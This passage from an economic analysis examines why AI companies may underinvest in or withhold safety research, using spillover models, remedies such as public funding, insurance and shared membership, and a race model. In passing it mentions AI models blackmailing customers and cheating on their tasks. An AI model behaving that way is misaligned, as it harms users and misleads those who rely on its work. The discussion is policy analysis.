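Guidance would probably be enough for the warnings and test results that companies share now, but it would give less protection to a joint pause. As Felstead points out, competitors and customers can sue whatever the government's view, and a new administration can change that view. Companies that wanted to pause together without legal risk would need Congress to permit or require it.

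Excluding competitors can also be illegal. In 1945 the Supreme Court ruled against the Associated Press, whose members shared news with one another and could block rival newspapers from joining. An AI safety club could face a similar challenge if it set industry-wide standards and denied competitors the methods needed to meet them.

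## What excludability does to free-riding

Keeping safety research private usefully prevents free-riding, because competitors that can't copy a method have to do their own research. But if every company works in secret, the industry pays for much the same research several times. A simple model with invented figures helps to compare these two effects.

### An illustration with three companies

Suppose three identical companies each spend *x* million dollars a year on safety research. Each can use all of its own research and a fraction *s* of each rival's, where *s* is the spillover share. The total research a company can use is therefore

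*X* = *x* + 2*sx*

Its benefit from that research is 60 ln *X* million dollars, where ln is the natural logarithm. Every doubling of *X* adds about $42 million, so early research is worth much more than later research.

A company acting alone takes its rivals' spending as given. Another $1 million of its own research adds about 60/*X* million dollars to its benefit, so it keeps spending until 60/*X* falls to 1, which happens at *X* = 60. Its rivals do the same. This means that *x*(1 + 2*s*) = 60, and each company spends

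*x* = 60 / (1 + 2*s*)

If the companies set their budgets together, they also count how much each one's research benefits the other two. Another $1 million then adds 60(1 + 2*s*)/*X* to their combined benefit. They stop at *X* = 60(1 + 2*s*), where each spends $60 million regardless of the spillover share *s*.

| Spillover share | Each spends, acting alone | Each can use, acting alone | Each spends, acting together | Each can use, acting together |
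| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 (secrecy) | $60 million | 60 | $60 million | 60 |
| 0.5 | $30 million | 60 | $60 million | 120 |
| 1 (full sharing) | $20 million | 60 | $60 million | 180 |

Secrecy ends free-riding, but the same protection then costs the industry $180 million instead of the $60 million it would cost with full sharing. The companies would prefer to share and free-ride, because each would save $40 million a year compared with secrecy. Setting their budgets together as well would be worth another $26 million to each.

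The public gains less from sharing alone. Each company still has only 60 to use, so its products are no safer than under secrecy. The public gets more protection only if the companies share and also keep spending.

Sharing helps immediately if nobody expected it. If three companies have each done 60 units of research in secret and then release everything, each has 180. They then have little reason to do more until some of that research goes out of date. But a company that expects its rivals to release their work will cut its own research budget beforehand.

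Only some of these results depend on the logarithm. Companies acting alone end up with the same usable research at every spillover share as long as they care only about the total and each extra dollar buys the same amount. Joint spending stays at exactly $60 million because of the logarithm. With full sharing, the split between companies is arbitrary, so one company could pay the whole $60 million while the other two pay nothing.

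### When a rival's research is no substitute

The model assumes that a rival's research, once available, replaces a company's own. This is about right for software. Apollo Research, for example, dropped its own testing software when it could use the British government's. The assumption fits a paper on a new training method less well, because a company needs experienced staff to make the method work.

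Cohen and Levinthal (1989) argued in *Innovation and Learning* that firms do research partly to learn from competitors and universities. Spillovers may then encourage research, since a firm with no researchers can't use them.

The result changes if a company's own research and its rivals' research are multiplied instead of added, so that *X* = *x* × *R*^*s*, where *R* is the two rivals' combined spending. The benefit becomes 60 ln *x* + 60*s* ln *R*. The rivals' spending still helps the company but no longer affects what it gains from its own next dollar, so each company spends 60 whatever the spillover share *s*.

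That removes the free-riding, but the companies still underspend. If they decided together, each would spend $60(1 + *s*) million, or $120 million with full sharing, because each company's research makes its rivals' research more useful. Alignment research is probably somewhere between the two versions, with tools closer to the first and new methods closer to the second.

*On closed-door AI safety research* suggests a related advantage of secrecy, which is that a company that has to build its own safety team may understand its methods better and put them into products more carefully. It would also have fewer people and less computing power left for making models more capable.

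### Doing the research and releasing it

A company decides whether to release a piece of research after it has paid for it. By then the cost of the research no longer matters. The company gains from release if

benefit to it from rivals' safer models > advantage it gives up + cost of release

The benefit may come from a lower risk of a disaster that would hurt the whole industry. Releasing the work takes effort, including writing it up and removing anything dangerous.

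Suppose a project would cost $10 million and be worth $6 million to each of three companies. A company that finished and released it would gain another $2 million from its rivals' safer models, but would give up $0.5 million of advantage and spend $0.5 million on the release, for a net gain of $1 million from releasing. Even so, it would not start the project, because its total return of $7 million would be less than the cost. The project would have been worth more than $18 million to the three companies together.

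Companies can therefore share all the research they finish and still do too little of it, and someone who looked only for signs of secrecy would miss this problem.

Releasing results can also discourage research if doing so gives up a large advantage. *Knowledge Spillovers and Corporate Investment in Scientific Research* (Arora, Belenzon and Sheer, 2021) studied 800,000 corporate publications from 1980 to 2015 and the patents that cited them. Firms produced more research when their own inventions used it, and less when their rivals used it.

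In the three-company model, a company loses nothing when rivals use its work. Suppose instead that every dollar of research that reaches a rival costs its originator 25 cents in lost business. With full sharing, each dollar of research reaches two rivals, so it costs the originator $1.50 in total. The companies stop spending when each has $40 million of research to use, which means each spends only $13.3 million. In this case, secrecy gives better protection than sharing.

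The result reverses if rivals' safety is worth more to a company than the advantage it loses. If each company gained a net 10 cents for every dollar of work that reached a rival, it would spend $25 million, have $75 million worth of work to use, and release its own work willingly. That $25 million is still less than half of what would be best for the group.

A warning can also reveal a company's lead. A company can usually warn others about a dangerous capability only after seeing it in one of its own models, so the warning hints at how far ahead the company is. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a rival that hears such a warning and decides whether to bring forward its next research investment. If the evidence of danger also suggests that the company is a strong enough competitor, the rival sometimes speeds up, even though the warning proves that the danger is real.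 This would hurt the most advanced companies most, so they stay silent more often.

Ding's model covers warnings, not methods. A paper on training a model to refuse harmful requests probably reveals much less than a warning would about what the developer's next model can do.

### Why a company might share safety but guard capabilities

Some people on AI safety forums argue that companies will share their safety research, guard their capabilities research, and still invest too little in safety. Their argument starts from how customers react when a product fails.

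If ChatGPT can't solve a customer's problem, Anthropic can easily show that Claude can, and the customer switches. If ChatGPT blackmails a customer, Anthropic will struggle to prove that Claude is safer, because such failures are rare, and the customer may give up on AI altogether. Customers can also recover from a capability failure by trying another model, whereas extinction is irreversible. A company therefore gains business from a rival's capability failures but loses business from the rival's safety failures, which favours releasing safety research. But each company receives only part of the benefit of its own safety work, so it does too little.

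*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* supports part of this argument. Customers can see an industry's reputation more easily than the quality of one company's product, so a careless company can free-ride on its competitors' good name. However, ordinary users can see everyday reliability fairly easily by reading reviews and comparing published error rates. Businesses have more trouble judging what will happen when they use an AI system widely.

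Some safety differences are as easy to demonstrate as differences in capability. If one model refuses a customer's harmless request, the customer can try it on another. Critics of the forum argument say that most safety research goes into improvements that are this easy to demonstrate, though others reply that it no longer does. A model that cheats on its tasks is also a worse product. *On closed-door AI safety research* points out that a company may want to keep a reliable fix for such cheating to itself.

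The free-riding argument fits extinction risk better. A comment on *On closed-door AI safety research* compares a company that advertises a lower risk of extinction to one that promises part of its revenue to climate charities. Each customer bears only a tiny share of the risk, so they won't pay much to reduce it. A company would therefore lose little advantage by sharing a method that protects only against extinction, but it also has little commercial reason to develop one.

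The argument also omits embarrassment as a reason for secrecy. A company that finds a safety method but considers it too expensive to use may keep it private, even if publishing it would give competitors no advantage, because people might ask why the company wasn't using it.

The mixed evidence on what companies publish fits a narrower version of the argument. Companies have good reason to share methods that prevent rare disasters, but less reason to share methods that make a product noticeably better. Much alignment work does both. For example, methods for checking work that is too difficult for people to judge could make models safer and more useful.

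### Matching remedies to outputs

The model can also suggest whether an output suffers more from too little production or too little use. Suppose first that all three companies raise their spending to 60 while the spillover share stays the same. Each gains

60 ln(1 + 2*s*) − 60 + 60/(1 + 2*s*)

Suppose instead that they share everything but still choose their own budgets. Each then saves

60/(1 + 2*s*) − 20

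Higher spending is worth more than fuller sharing when ln(1 + 2*s*) is greater than 2/3, which means a spillover share *s* above about 0.47. Below that, fuller sharing is worth more. The table applies this threshold to the spillover shares from the earlier invented examples, with 0.9 assumed for open tools.

| Output | Spillover share | Each spends | Gain from higher spending | Gain from full sharing |
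| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Published ideas | 0.78 | $23.4 million | $19.8 million | $3.4 million |
| Open tools | 0.9 | $21.4 million | $23.2 million | $1.4 million |
| Classifiers | 0.3 | $37.5 million | $5.7 million | $17.5 million |
| Know-how | 0.3 | $37.5 million | $5.7 million | $17.5 million |
| Safety-tuned weights, copied by distillation | 0.18 | $44.1 million | $2.6 million | $24.1 million |

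#### Published ideas

The more likely problem with published ideas is that too few are produced, so public funding suits them best. The case for it is strongest for exploratory research, which *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* predicts companies will neglect because of its upfront costs and spillovers. The paper adds that ideas and algorithms spill over more than other business assets.

The insurance paper contrasts this with improvements to RLHF and its descendants, which companies have refined extensively and use in their main products. Such improvements need little public money. Many experts doubt that they will be enough for more capable systems and want designs that are safe from the start or that come with mathematical guarantees. The paper also cites a survey in which 70% of machine-learning experts thought safety research should have more or much more priority. The survey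 measured opinion rather than spending, but its result is consistent with the economic argument.

Besides public grants, the paper proposes compulsory insurance against AI catastrophes, ideally through a single insurer that the AI companies own together. Because every company would have to join, the insurer could pay for research useful to all of them without any member free-riding. American nuclear operators also own an insurer jointly. To buy cover from it, they must belong to the industry's safety body, whose inspections affect their premiums.

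Such an insurer would have no reason to pay for a speculative new way of building AI unrelated to its members' existing products. Public grants would still have to cover that work, which may be the most neglected. The paper's author works for an AI insurance company, so the author's enthusiasm for insurance deserves some caution.

Ideas that a company has already developed but not published are used too little. Paying the company to publish them addresses this better than a grant for new research. *On closed-door AI safety research* suggests tax breaks for publishing work that improves results on independent safety tests. Without such a condition, companies would be rewarded for publishing trivial papers.

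Subsidizing warnings could backfire, because in Ding's model a subsidy produces more warnings but also makes each one more likely to set off a rival's acceleration. Adding a narrower confidential channel can greatly reduce the acceleration per warning, so shared membership is a better remedy than a subsidy here.

#### Tools, data and test sets

Open tools have a high spillover share, and their main shortage is of paid maintainers. Public funding fits them well.

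Keeping a dataset private prevents free-riding, but it also means that companies that could learn from the data never see it. Selling access would suit artificial data that contains no customer secrets. Sharing within a membership group suits records of real attacks and secret test questions.

#### Reward models and safety classifiers

Companies already have strong reasons to make good classifiers, especially if they can't sell a new model without one, so underuse is a likelier problem than underinvestment. A government or charity could pay a company to publish an older classifier or the recipe for a current one. For reward models, the recipe is often the better purchase, because a reward model made for one family of models may train another badly. Details that would help people evade a classifier should be shared only within a group with limited membership.

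Shared membership works best if the companies share results rather than merely agree on budgets. In *Cooperative and Noncooperative R&D in Duopoly with Spillovers*, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin (1988) modelled two competing firms whose research lowers their production costs. Firms that set their research budgets together spend more than firms acting alone when the share of each firm's research that spills over to the other is above 0.5, and less when it is below.

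One firm's research lowers the other's costs through spillovers, but it also makes the first firm a tougher competitor. When spillovers are small, the harm to the other firm outweighs the benefit, so two firms maximising their joint profit do less research than they would if they set their budgets separately. For one invented set of costs and demand in this model, joint budgeting reduces research by 56% when there are no spillovers and multiplies it by 2.8 when spillovers are complete.

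Joint spending never falls below 60 in the three-company model because the model leaves out this competitive harm. Where safety wins customers, d'Aspremont and Jacquemin's model is more accurate. In that case, an agreement to limit spending on private classifiers could leave everyone less safe, while an agreement to exchange the results would raise the spillover share and give companies more reason to invest. They warn that their model ignores many important features of research, and the model concerns production costs rather than safety.

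#### Know-how

The model fits know-how less well because it treats sharing as free. Experienced researchers can't teach three companies at once, so the $17.5 million in the table overstates what full sharing could save. Large companies near each other can hire each other's staff, so smaller or more distant companies most need help acquiring know-how. Public funding for training programmes such as MATS would add skilled researchers without taking any from existing teams.

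#### Safety-tuned weights

The table overstates the case for sharing weights in full. Weights appear to be the best candidate because the model behind the table includes only the value of safety, not the capabilities that a company would give away with them. Other businesses can buy access to the AI model instead. Free-riding is therefore not a good reason for any of the four remedies.

A company that completely controls its model's weights may still spend too little on making the model safe. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) analyzes a company that rents its language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it to answer customers. The provider's safety training helps all of them, while each agency can add training that helps only itself. The agencies bargain over the price of access, so the provider captures only part of the value of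 making its model safer. It may therefore invest less than would be best for the industry, whereas competition generally pushes the agencies to invest more.

Providers underinvest in safety here because customers do not pay for its full benefit, not because rivals copy it, so changing the spillover share would not solve the problem. In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum for safety raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. The model covers everyday failures such as bad advice, not catastrophes.

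### When better safety research speeds up the race

All these calculations assume that companies develop new models at the same speed whatever happens to safety research. But a company that feels safer may develop them faster.

Gan models three companies during a period that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company chooses how much of its computing power to put into capabilities research. Reaching the end of this period earlier improves a company's chance of winning a large commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any company ruins all three. Each company considers only its own share of the danger its speed creates.

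In the baseline, each company puts half its computing power into capabilities research and 5% into safety research. The period lasts 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. These figures come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and Gan uses them as an illustration rather than an estimate. If the companies followed a common rule chosen to maximise their joint payoff, the period would last 69 months and the chance of catastrophe would be 6%.

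Gan then changes how much safety knowledge a month of research produces:

| Productivity of safety research | Chance of catastrophe at the old speed | Computing power the companies then put into capabilities | Resulting chance of catastrophe | Share of the gain lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Baseline | 75% | 50% | 75% | |
| 1.25 times | 63% | 61% | 66% | 26% |
| 1.5 times | 51% | 78% | 59% | 34% |
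| 2 times | 32% | 95% | 44% | 29% |

In this model, more productive safety research makes the world considerably safer, but faster racing cancels 26–34% of the gain it would bring at a fixed speed. A funder should therefore expect about two-thirds to three-quarters of that gain.

Requiring more safety research has a similar effect. If every company had to put 25% of its computing power into safety research instead of 5%, they would raise capabilities research from 50% to 75% by using less to serve customers. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54%.

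Less productive safety research can also speed up the race. When Gan reduces its productivity by a quarter, the companies speed up to 95%, and the chance of catastrophe rises to 89%. A company slows down if an extra month of safety research removes enough danger to be worth the delay. A month removes little danger if the research is unproductive, or if it is so productive that little danger remains. The 26–34% figure therefore depends on the baseline, and Gan reports it only for the case with a 75% chance of catastrophe.

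The companies in Gan's model don't choose their safety budgets, so the model can't show how much they would free-ride. The improvement reaches all three companies at once, as it would if someone published a method and everyone adopted it. A company that kept the method private might race differently from its rivals, but Gan doesn't examine that case.

Another of Gan's results is that if every company published its capabilities findings immediately, none could get ahead, and all would slow to the pace they would have chosen together. Real releases would have a weaker effect because they arrive late, leave some work private and reach foreign competitors. The result also covers only capabilities findings. A company that publishes only its safety methods keeps its lead in capabilities and has the same commercial incentive to race.
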